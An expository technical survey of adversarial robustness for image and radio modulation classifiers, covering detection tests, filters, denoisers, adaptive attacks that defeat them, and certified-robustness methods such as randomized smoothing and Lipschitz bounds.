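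RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models listed there. The largest category, with 98 models, uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. These models averaged 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under attack. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks first a model by Bartoldson that has the same underlying architecture.

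The best model still misclassified about a quarter of the images at a budget known in advance. AutoAttack is only a collection of attacks, so the true error rate could be higher. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives some reason to think it is not much higher, because a differently designed attack called BETA did about as well as AutoAttack in the paper's tests.

Robust models also have lower clean accuracy here. Bunzel compared each model with the best ordinarily trained classifier for the same data and found average losses of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the category. Some of that gap reflects differences in architecture. The average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points when the comparison was with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

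## Why do statistical tests and filters fail against an attacker who knows them?

Statistical defences rely on attacked signals having different statistics from clean ones. A detector uses the difference to reject suspicious signals, while a filter or denoiser uses it to remove the perturbation before classification. An attacker who knows that difference can look for a perturbation that doesn't produce it.

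### Tests on batches of signals

*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposed two early tests for radio. The defender in its scenario is a jammer that listens for BPSK signals, because many packets begin with a BPSK preamble and corrupting the preamble destroys the packet. The transmitter perturbs its own signal so that the jammer's classifier mistakes BPSK for something else.

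The first test uses the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), which for a window of K samples is

PAPR = max |x_k|² / ((1/K) Σ |x_k|²).

Each modulation has a characteristic distribution of peak-to-average ratios, and a perturbation that barely changes the I and Q values can visibly change the amplitudes. A channel that only scales the signal doesn't affect the ratio, because it scales the peak and the average by the same factor, but overlapping echoes can change it.

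The second test uses the probabilities p₁, …, p_C that the classifier assigns to the C modulations. Their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when one modulation has probability 1 and largest when all the probabilities are equal. For most clean signals, a well-trained network assigns nearly all the probability to one modulation, but the FGSM perturbations in the paper left the probabilities widely spread.

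Both tests compare a set of values from received signals with a set from clean ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used four modulations from a DeepSig dataset, with 1,024 I/Q samples per window, and an FGSM attack that cut accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%. The table gives the p-values for attacked signals.

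| Modulation | PAPR, 50 windows | PAPR, 200 windows | Entropy, 50 windows | Entropy, 200 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻⁸¹ |
| QPSK | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 8PSK | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| QAM16 | 0.24 | 0.014 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻²² |

The entropy test is far more sensitive than the PAPR test. The PAPR test misses the attack on QAM16 when the test uses only 50 windows, because a QAM16 signal's amplitude varies with the data and 1,024 samples are too few to average out that variation.

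The paper reports single comparisons and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Some of its comparisons between clean signals would count as attacks at the usual 5% threshold. Two sets of 50 clean BPSK windows gave a PAPR p-value of 0.0044, and two sets of 50 clean QAM16 windows gave an entropy p-value of 0.02. Also, every window in the attacked sets was perturbed. If an attacker perturbed only one window in five, the gap between the distributions would shrink to a fifth of its size, and the receiver would need many more windows to detect it. Even then, the test would show only that something was wrong with the batch, not which windows were attacked. A later review, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020), notes that the effectiveness of the output test depends on the waveform and the propagation channel.

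The attacker in these experiments used plain FGSM and made no attempt to pass either test.

### Rejecting individual signals

Neural rejection tests each window separately. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, applied it to the VT-CNN2 network on the RML2016.10a dataset. A support vector machine classifier takes the values from the network's last feature layer and scores each modulation by how close these values lie to selected training examples. If the highest score is below a threshold Θ, the receiver rejects the window.

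The method assumes that attacked signals end up in unusual places in feature space. To support this, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues measured how far the network's internal values at each layer moved from those for the clean signal. Under a gradient attack, the distance grew with each layer. Random noise of the same power had a much smaller effect at the last layer.

To make VT-CNN2 less overconfident, they also added Gaussian noise to the training windows and smoothed the labels. The target for a QPSK window became 0.909 for QPSK and 0.009 for each of the other ten modulations, instead of 1 and 0. To estimate the benefit, they divided the score gap between the true modulation and its nearest rival by the gradient of that gap. The quotient, which approximates how much each input number must change to close the gap, rose from 0.00113 to 0.00167, an increase of about 3.4 dB in perturbation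 power.

This attacker knows the defence and computes gradients through both the support vector machine and the network. The attack succeeds only if the perturbed window gets a wrong label and a score above Θ. At this threshold, the receiver rejects 10% of the clean windows it would otherwise classify correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an SNR of 10 dB, counting rejection of an attacked window as correct.

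| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Neural rejection, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Neural rejection, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 8PSK | 1.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| QAM64 | 12.7 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| CPFSK | 65.7 | 97.8 | 1.6 | 34.5 |
| GFSK | 74.5 | 89.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 |
| AM-DSB | 61.0 | 85.9 | 21.0 | 61.3 |
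| AM-SSB | 16.5 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 59.2 |

Neural rejection helps in every case except PAM4 against the weaker attack. But when the perturbation is as strong as the noise, it protects fewer than one in ten BPSK, QPSK or 8PSK windows.

An attack that takes many steps might do more damage than this one, which takes a single step. Each training example's influence on the support vector machine's score falls off exponentially with squared distance. The features of a clean QPSK window lie far from the 8PSK examples, so the gradient there contains much information about how to leave the QPSK region but little about how to reach the 8PSK region. One long step may end in the empty space between them, where the receiver rejects the window. With many steps, the attack could correct its direction along the way.

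### Filters and denoisers

A low-pass filter works as a defence only if clean signals and perturbations occupy different frequencies. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, found that they do in RML2016.10a. They computed the spectrum of each 128-sample window, with frequencies indexed from 0 to 127. At an SNR of 18 dB, most of the clean signals' energy lay below index 15, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread much more widely.

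They then applied a second-order Butterworth filter, whose power gain at frequency ω is 1/(1 + (ω/ω_c)⁴) for a cut-off frequency ω_c. Averaged over the 11 modulations, the filter reduced the power of clean signals by 1.94 dB and that of the perturbations by 2.47 dB, which removed about 36% of the signal's energy and 43% of the perturbation's. AM-SSB signals fared far worse than the rest, losing 9.79 dB while the perturbations added to them lost only 2.99 dB. Without AM-SSB, the filter's net advantage (the perturbations' average loss minus the signals') rises from about 0.5 to 1.3 dB.

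Despite these small differences, a classifier trained on filtered signals was on average about 20% more accurate under FGSM and PGD than one trained in the ordinary way. Retraining may account for part of this gain, since a network trained without high frequencies cannot learn to depend on them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues combine the filter, which they don't treat as sufficient, with randomized smoothing to obtain a certificate.

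Denoisers learn from data what to remove. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An engineer trains a denoising autoencoder D by adding noise n to each clean window x and minimising the average of ‖D(x + n) − x‖². Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller mention that pre-training a classifier as an autoencoder weakened their attack, and they expected a denoising version to cope better with receiver noise, but they give no figures.

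The denoiser that Liu and colleagues compared with adversarial training comes from a newer family, the diffusion models used to generate images. During training, it receives a mixture of a clean window x and Gaussian noise n,

x_t = t x + (1 − t) n,

and learns to recover x. At t = 0 the input is pure noise and at t = 1 it is clean. In use, the receiver feeds in the received window as it stands, together with a fixed value of t that tells the network how noisy to consider it. Liu and colleagues found that under gradient attacks no value was right for all conditions. With a low t, the network removed parts of the signal along with the perturbation, and with a high t it left strong perturbations in place. The best t fell as the attack grew stronger. At their chosen setting, accuracy on clean signals was 10% higher, in relative terms, than that of the adversarially trained network.

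Liu and colleagues assume that clean signals occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible windows, and that attacks push a window off it, an assumption carried over from natural images. Even among attacks designed without regard to the denoiser, PGD with momentum, which accumulates gradients from earlier steps, beat the denoiser more often than ordinary PGD at every strength tested. The paper's definition of an attack, a search for a small perturbation that changes the recognition network's output, does not include the denoiser.

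### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

An ordinary attack looks for a small perturbation that changes the label. To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds a term to the quantity being minimised:

‖δ‖₂² + c [ ℓ(x + δ) + d(x + δ) ].

Here ℓ is positive until the classifier gives the wrong label, d is positive until the detector accepts the input, and c sets the balance between success and keeping the perturbation small. If both terms have useful gradients, the same step-by-step search still works. Bahramali and colleagues used an attack of this kind when they trained a generator to produce noise-like perturbations.

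A test based on a single number is easy to evade. A window of 1,024 I/Q samples contains 2,048 real numbers, and the PAPR is one quantity computed from them. The attacker can keep the PAPR constant, at least for small perturbations, by removing the component of δ along the PAPR's gradient and making sure that no other sample overtakes the peak. This rules out roughly one direction in 2,048, so the perturbation keeps almost all of its effect unless the classifier is vulnerable mainly in that direction.

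The best evidence that such attacks work comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but not its weights. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests did.

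One of the ten, which closely resembles the batch tests for radio, checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It did not detect the Carlini–Wagner attack with 100 MNIST images or with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. FGSM perturbations are easier to detect, so a receiver that recognises them in batches of 50 may still miss those of a better attack.

The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. One of the better ones estimates how densely training examples surround an input in the network's last hidden layer, and rejects inputs in sparse regions. On MNIST, the attacker evaded it by adding a penalty for low density, which raised the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack was enough, because adversarial images lay in denser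 regions than the originals 80% of the time.

Finding the right penalty sometimes took more than one attempt. The most resistant detector runs the network many times, randomly switching off some of its units, and rejects inputs whose label varies. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and detector into one function and attacked that. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, so it would have seemed fairly successful if they had stopped there. They then looked for a perturbation that gave the target label in many copies of the network at once, each with random units switched off, and fooled the defence 98% of the time.

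Three years later, researchers routinely tested their defences with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the papers had included some kind of adaptive test, but in many cases the researchers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence, without enough thought about the new one.

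Like the entropy test, one of these defences looks for anomalies in the classifier's output. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much, on the assumption that adversarial images are less stable than clean ones. Its inventors claimed that it detects 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave recognisable traces. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, while attacks that minimise the perturbation stop just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. They therefore chose a clean image from another class and adjusted the attacked image until the classifier gave both images the same scores. The detector's two versions caught 17% and 10% of these attacked images. When they also averaged over the noise in the calculation, the detector caught none.

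An attacker could try the same on the radio test. The spread-out probabilities that Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller observed come from a single FGSM step of fixed size, which often leaves the input between classes. An attacker who matches the scores of a typical clean QPSK window will also get a typical entropy.

### Perturbations that pass through the filter

A linear filter multiplies the input by a matrix F, so the classifier receives

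F(x + δ) = Fx + Fδ.

If ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the classifier's input, the gradient with respect to the transmitted perturbation is Fᵀ∇L. An attacker who knows the filter F can compute this as easily as before. Multiplying by Fᵀ suppresses the frequencies the filter blocks, so the resulting attack automatically puts its energy in the passband.

In a window scaled to unit energy, a perturbation with a norm of 0.1 has a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB. If the perturbation is spread out and a filter removes 90% of its energy, the norm falls to 0.032 and the PSR at the classifier falls to −30 dB. An attacker who knows the filter can put the same power within its passband instead. If the filter then removes only 1% of the energy, the norm is 0.0995 and the PSR is about −20 dB, so the attacker regains almost all of the 10 dB.

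The filter may still force the informed attacker to use more power, because the most damaging direction for the unfiltered classifier may lie partly outside the passband. Suppose that the spread-out perturbation follows the gradient, that only 10% of the gradient's energy is in the passband, and that the perturbation would raise the loss by 1 without a filter. An ideal filter reduces that increase to 0.1. With the same filter, the best in-band perturbation of equal power raises the loss by √0.1, or about 0.32. To raise the loss by 1 again, the uninformed attacker needs 20 dB more power and the informed attacker needs 10 dB more.

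This calculation assumes the classifier's gradient stays the same. A network retrained on filtered signals can use only in-band features and may become more sensitive to changes in them, which would shrink or eliminate the remaining 10 dB.

Experiments with images suggest that this can happen. One defence in Carlini and Wagner's study blurs each image with a low-pass filter that averages over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels. The blur corrected 80% of the adversarial images that only just crossed the decision boundary, and an attacker unaware of it needed perturbations three times as large to overcome it. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as one more layer of the network and attacked the whole, they needed perturbations no larger than without the defence.

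They found much the same with a defence that confines the attacker to the main directions in which clean images vary, by projecting each image onto the leading principal components and discarding the rest. With 25 of the 784 components, a small fully connected network was nearly three times as robust as with all of them, but still less robust than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence. Putting the projection in front of a convolutional network did not make that network more robust.

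Radar research has followed the same pattern of a defence followed by an attack adapted to it. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022), a band-pass filter cut the success rate of a universal perturbation by 34% at one noise budget. The paper then proposes a perturbation designed to withstand the filter and timing errors.

Denoisers are also vulnerable to an attacker who knows them. The best linear denoiser multiplies each frequency by S/(S + N), where S and N are the powers of the signal and noise at that frequency. This factor is 0.91 where the signal is ten times stronger than the noise and 0.09 where it is ten times weaker, so the denoiser removes little of a perturbation placed at frequencies where the signal is strong. A neural denoiser is more flexible, but it must also let through whatever resembles a clean signal. Maroto and colleagues' perturbations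 that turn QAM16 into QAM64 would pass even a perfect denoiser, because the result is a valid QAM64 signal.

Denoising networks are usually differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through them. For those that are not, Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple approximation. The attacker runs the real denoiser to compute the output but computes the gradient as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged. This often works because a good denoiser changes its input only slightly.

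### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

All this evidence concerns particular defences, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt that a better detector would succeed. It proves that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

A detector is robust at a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 and the receiver obtains the result, x̂. The new classifier works as follows.

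1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts, the classifier returns its label.
2. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any other input x′ it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust up to distance ε and has accepted x′, so the label of x′ must be correct. The argument is the same as in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

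The theorem holds for any distance, including the ℓ2 norm of an I/Q window. Halving the norm reduces the power by 6 dB, so a detector that withstood every perturbation at a PSR of −14 dB would yield a classifier that withstood every perturbation at −20 dB, with the same error rate.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published image detectors. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% against ℓ2 perturbations of size 2.9 on CIFAR-10. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The results in 12 of the 14 papers implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, though none of the papers included that claim. Either the researchers had unintentionally solved a much harder problem or their tests were too weak. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors.

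A robust detector could exist despite the theorem, even if nobody can build an equally good practical classifier. The classifier that the theorem constructs has to search a continuous region for an input that a neural network accepts, which is generally intractable. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. His construction needs no extra data, so the classifier would be remarkable even if it were slow, though he concedes that the question is open. The theorem is about detectors that judge one input at a time, so it does not directly cover tests on batches of signals.

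One can also turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The detector will also reject some clean signals, those on which the classifier was not robust. Results for certified defences fit this relationship closely. A certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The option to reject seems to let a defence withstand perturbations about twice as large at similar accuracy.

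### What tests and filters still achieve

Carlini and Wagner called a detector broken if the perturbations that evaded it remained invisible to people. By that standard, the detector based on randomly thinned networks failed on CIFAR-10, although evading it took perturbations about five times as large. In radio, power grows with the square of the norm, so doubling the norm takes 6 dB more power and a fivefold increase takes 25 times the power, which an attacker might not have. Experiments would have to show whether radio detectors force a comparable increase in power, and the neural rejection results suggest a smaller one for phase-shift keying.

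Tests and filters stop attackers who have not prepared for them. The detector based on thinned networks caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. Preparation takes skill. Tramèr and colleagues stress that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. But the attacker has to do that analysis only once for each type of defence. Keeping the weights secret adds little protection. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different data and attacked the copy, 98% of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original.

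A better argument for these defences is that a radio attacker faces physical limits. Image researchers let the attacker set every pixel exactly, whereas a radio attacker controls only what leaves the antenna. According to *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021), an attacker in a real channel knows too little to directly solve the optimisation problem that defines the best attack. A detector makes the attack harder still, because the received signal must be misclassified and also have scores or a PAPR that the detector accepts. Kim and colleagues found that an attack lost much of its effect when the attacker did not know the exact channel, even with no detector to evade.

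These limits are weakest when the attacker is the transmitter, as in the scenarios of Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller and of the neural rejection study, because such an attacker knows the signal exactly and has no trouble with timing. The attacker's own receiver must still decode the message, so *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) designs perturbations that mislead an eavesdropper's classifier while keeping the bit error rate low. This is harder if the eavesdropper filters out out-of-band perturbations, which do little harm to the intended receiver because it also filters its input. In-band perturbations remain after filtering and can corrupt the data.

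*Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) shows a way around even this constraint. The transmitter passes its signal through a digital filter chosen to mislead the eavesdropper, so it uses no power on an added perturbation. The intended receiver applies the inverse filter to recover the original signal.

Other physical limits help the attacker. Ordinary radio hardware transmits within a limited band, so an attacker with cheap equipment may send in-band perturbations without knowing that the receiver has a filter.

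## What does it mean for a prediction to be provably constant?

The prediction of a classifier f at an input x is provably constant within a radius R if there is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.

R is then a certified radius at x. (Some theorems require the norm to be strictly less than R, which excludes only perturbations of exactly that size.) The guarantee holds however the attacker finds the perturbation, so it covers FGSM, PGD, universal perturbations, the output of a trained generator and methods not yet invented, provided that the perturbation that reaches the classifier has a norm of at most R.

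### "No attack found" and "no attack exists"

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is constant, although one successful attack disproves it. When a defence has only passed tests, we can say only that a specific attack found no adversarial perturbation, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each of the 256 numbers in a window by one fixed amount, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible perturbations, or about 10⁷⁷. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all together.

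*SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), treats certification as finding the smallest margin by which the predicted label wins. If that margin is positive everywhere within the radius, the prediction is constant there. An attack such as PGD can stop short of the worst perturbation, so it gives an upper bound on the minimum margin. A certification method calculates a lower bound. Suppose PGD gets the margin down to 0.4 and the calculated lower bound is −0.3. The true minimum lies somewhere in between, so it is still unknown whether any perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. A better attack that reached −0.1 would show that one does, while a tighter lower bound of 0.1 would prove that none can.

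### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius within which the prediction can change. It is complete if it certifies every radius within which the prediction cannot change. Security depends on soundness, whereas an incomplete method only leaves some robust predictions uncertified.

Complete verification is NP-complete for the usual kinds of network, and the known complete methods, which rely on solvers, can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. According to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius unless P = NP.

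Soundness also depends on the program that does the calculation. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which complete methods were unsound in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding errors could cause the program to issue a false certificate.

### What the probability refers to

A deterministic method never issues a false certificate, but a probabilistic method can, with probability at most α, which researchers often set to 0.001. This probability comes from the random numbers that the method draws. If a researcher certifies 10,000 windows with α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10.

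Some work on robustness uses probability differently, by assuming that the disturbance itself is random. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) separates this case from the adversarial one. The difference matters because a classifier might keep its answer under 99.9% of random perturbations of a given size and still fail against an attacker who picks from the remaining 0.1%.

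The filtered-smoothing paper by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues and the paper by Cohen and colleagues define a probabilistic guarantee differently, although both use randomized smoothing, in which the receiver adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the network's most frequent answer. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues treat the classifier as random and require

P(f(x) = f(x + δ)) ≥ 1 − α for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

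Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as a fixed function with one answer for each input. Only the calculation is random, because a program must estimate from a sample how often each answer occurs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, if the program returns a label and a radius, the smoothed classifier gives that label everywhere within that radius of the input.

The two definitions place the words "for every δ" differently. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible perturbations, and on each run the classifier picks one at random and gives a wrong answer only to that one. Each perturbation succeeds with probability 0.001, so the classifier meets the filtered-smoothing paper's condition for α = 0.001. Yet some perturbation works on every run, and an attacker who learned the random choice would always succeed. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee rules this out because a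 valid certificate covers all perturbations at once. But if such a certificate is false, a perturbation it was supposed to cover may change the smoothed classifier's answer every time the attacker sends it.

The filtered-smoothing paper calculates its radii with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, so they are best read in the sense of that theorem. The paper's definition also requires a single ε that holds at every input. No useful classifier can meet this requirement literally, because two inputs just either side of a decision boundary are very close together and have different labels. In practice, the paper computes a separate radius for each window. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of the global property that a useful classifier can satisfy by abstaining on some inputs. Any two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same label, unless the classifier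 abstains on at least one of them. This puts a band of abstention at least ε wide between any two classes.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test windows that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation of norm up to R. Nobody can usually compute the true figure, but

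certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any tested attack.

Every correctly labelled window with a valid certificate is robust, and every robust window keeps its correct label under any attack the testers try. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 windows correctly, PGD causes errors on 300 of those, and a sound method certifies 450 of the remaining 600. True robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because the other 150 windows have neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness.

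The ordering holds only if all the figures refer to the same classifier, norm and budget. The certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier and the PGD accuracy of the network inside it are not bounds on the same quantity. Figures for different defences are also hard to compare, since a classifier with 60% accuracy under PGD may be less robust than one with 45% certified accuracy. With a probabilistic method, false certificates can make the measured certified accuracy slightly too high. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their measure approximate certified accuracy, though they found the difference negligible for small α.

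A better attack cannot lower a certified accuracy. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits and proved that its test error stays below 5.8% when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.1. The earlier results for adversarial training and statistical defences are all upper limits, like the one on the right of the inequality.

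### An exact certificate for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the exact radius is easy to compute. The classifier calculates a score w·x + b and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ, which is never larger in size than ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. The sign therefore cannot change while the norm of δ is below

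R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the input x = (2, 1) a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the radius is 5/5 = 1. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, which is (−0.6, −0.8). Moving x one unit in that direction gives (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. That point lies on the decision boundary, so no larger radius is possible and the method is complete as well as sound.

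If the two numbers were the I and Q values of a single sample, the signal's norm would be √5, or 2.24. A radius of 1 would then cover every perturbation at a PSR below −7 dB. Many stronger perturbations would be harmless too, because the radius describes only the worst direction. For example, adding (8, −6), which has a norm of 10, leaves the score at 5 because 3·8 − 4·6 = 0.

### From linear classifiers to networks

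A network's scores are not linear, but a limit on how fast they can change serves the same purpose. L is a Lipschitz constant for the list of scores F if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for all inputs and perturbations. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that a perturbation cannot change the label if its norm is below

R = margin / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the winning score and raise a rival score at the same time. If the winning score falls by a and the rival score rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖₂)². The margin shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2 L‖δ‖₂ and reaches that maximum when a and b are equal.

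With a margin of 1.2 and L = 10, the radius is 1.2/14.1, or 0.085. For a window scaled to unit energy, that is a PSR of about −21 dB. If L really is 10 but the engineer can only prove that it is at most 400, the certified radius falls to 0.0021, or about −53 dB, although the network is just as robust. Each tenfold increase in the bound on L lowers the certified power by 20 dB.

Bounds are often loose because the simplest way to compute one is to multiply the largest stretching factors of the layers. This product can exceed the true constant because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might do the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the factors is 2 × 2 = 4. Five such pairs in a row give a bound of 1,024.

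Even an exact L can give too small a radius. The linear classifier above can be written as a network whose second score is always 0. Its L is 5 and its scores at x = (2, 1) are 5 and 0, so the formula gives a radius of 5/(√2·5) = 0.71 instead of the true radius of 1. The same classifier can also be written with half the score going to one class and minus half to the other. The margin is still 5, but L falls to 5/√2, so the formula gives exactly 1.

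Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the bound is. For an ordinarily trained image classifier, their computed L was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant, and the median certified radius was 0.012. The DeepFool attack changed the label with perturbations of median norm 0.97. For a typical image, the true radius could therefore lie anywhere between these two values, a range of about 38 dB.

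They then trained a network for certification by adding √2cL to every wrong score during training, so the correct score had to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of c. The computed L was then only 1.42 times the estimate, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the size of the perturbations that had fooled the ordinary network. DeepFool's perturbations were typically 1.72 times the certified radius, leaving a gap of less than 5 dB in which robustness is unresolved.

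Such training reduces accuracy somewhat. For a larger network that reads house numbers, accuracy without an attack fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, and more than half of the test images had certified radii above 0.029. In a modified version, more than half had radii above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is extremely large, the best solution is a function that gives the same output for every input.

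### What a certificate leaves open

A receiver that labels every window QPSK has an unlimited radius at every input. On RML2016.10a, where the 11 modulations are equally common, it is right one time in eleven. Cullen and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a certificate contains no information about whether the label is right. Certified accuracy does take account of correctness, but computing it requires the true labels, which are available for researchers' test windows but not for the signals a receiver gets in service. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) makes the same distinction between robustness and accuracy, and warns that guarantees may give inexperienced users a false sense of security.

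A certified radius can be too large. Maroto and colleagues found perturbations that turn QAM16 into QAM64. If the certified radius around a QAM16 window includes one of these, the classifier must misclassify the resulting QAM64 signal as QAM16.

Each radius applies to one window, so the next window needs its own calculation, even if the modulation is the same. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often new windows from the same source will have a radius of at least R. That estimate can be wrong if the channel or hardware changes.

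The radius is also specific to one norm. For a window of 256 numbers, an ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/16. Cullen and colleagues add that the usual norms are unlikely to cover geometric changes such as rotations. In radio, for example, a phase shift rotates every I/Q sample by the same angle. A 6° shift moves a unit-energy window an ℓ2 distance of about 0.105, so a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 does not cover it, even though the modulation stays the same.

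The radius applies at one point in the receiver chain. If a filter comes before the certified classifier, the radius at the filter's input is the classifier's radius divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant, as Zhang, Zhong and colleagues prove. For a linear filter, this constant is the largest factor by which it can increase a signal's norm. A filter that doubles the amplitude at some frequency halves the radius. The Butterworth filter in the formula given earlier has a largest gain of 1, so the certified radius at its input is the same as the classifier's. The filter removes energy from FGSM and PGD perturbations, but this doesn't increase the certified radius, because an attacker can keep the perturbation within the passband.

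The same reasoning applies to the path from the attacker's antenna. If the path never multiplies the amplitude by more than 0.002, a radius of 0.1 at the receiver covers perturbations with a norm of up to 50 at the attacker's transmitter. But in the Rayleigh fading model that Kim and colleagues use, the channel coefficient has no upper limit, so a bound on transmitted power bounds received power only with some probability.

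### Certifying the signal that arrives

Researchers who measure certified accuracy start from the clean window x. A receiver under attack has only x′ = x + δ, where x is what it would have received without the attacker, noise included. It can compute a certified radius R′ at x′. Since x lies at a distance of ‖δ‖₂ from x′, it follows that

if ‖δ‖₂ < R′, then f(x) = f(x′).

In that case, the attacker has not changed the label. But the receiver cannot check the condition, because it never observes x or δ separately.

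The linear classifier shows why a certificate computed at the received signal cannot establish whether a perturbation has already changed the label. Suppose the receiver obtains x′ = (1.76, 0.68), where the score is 3 and the radius is 0.6. The clean signal may have been (2, 1), with a perturbation of norm 0.4 that left the label unchanged. It may also have been (1.28, 0.04), where the score is −1, with a perturbation of norm 0.8 that changed the label. The receiver computes the same certificate in both cases because x′ is the same.

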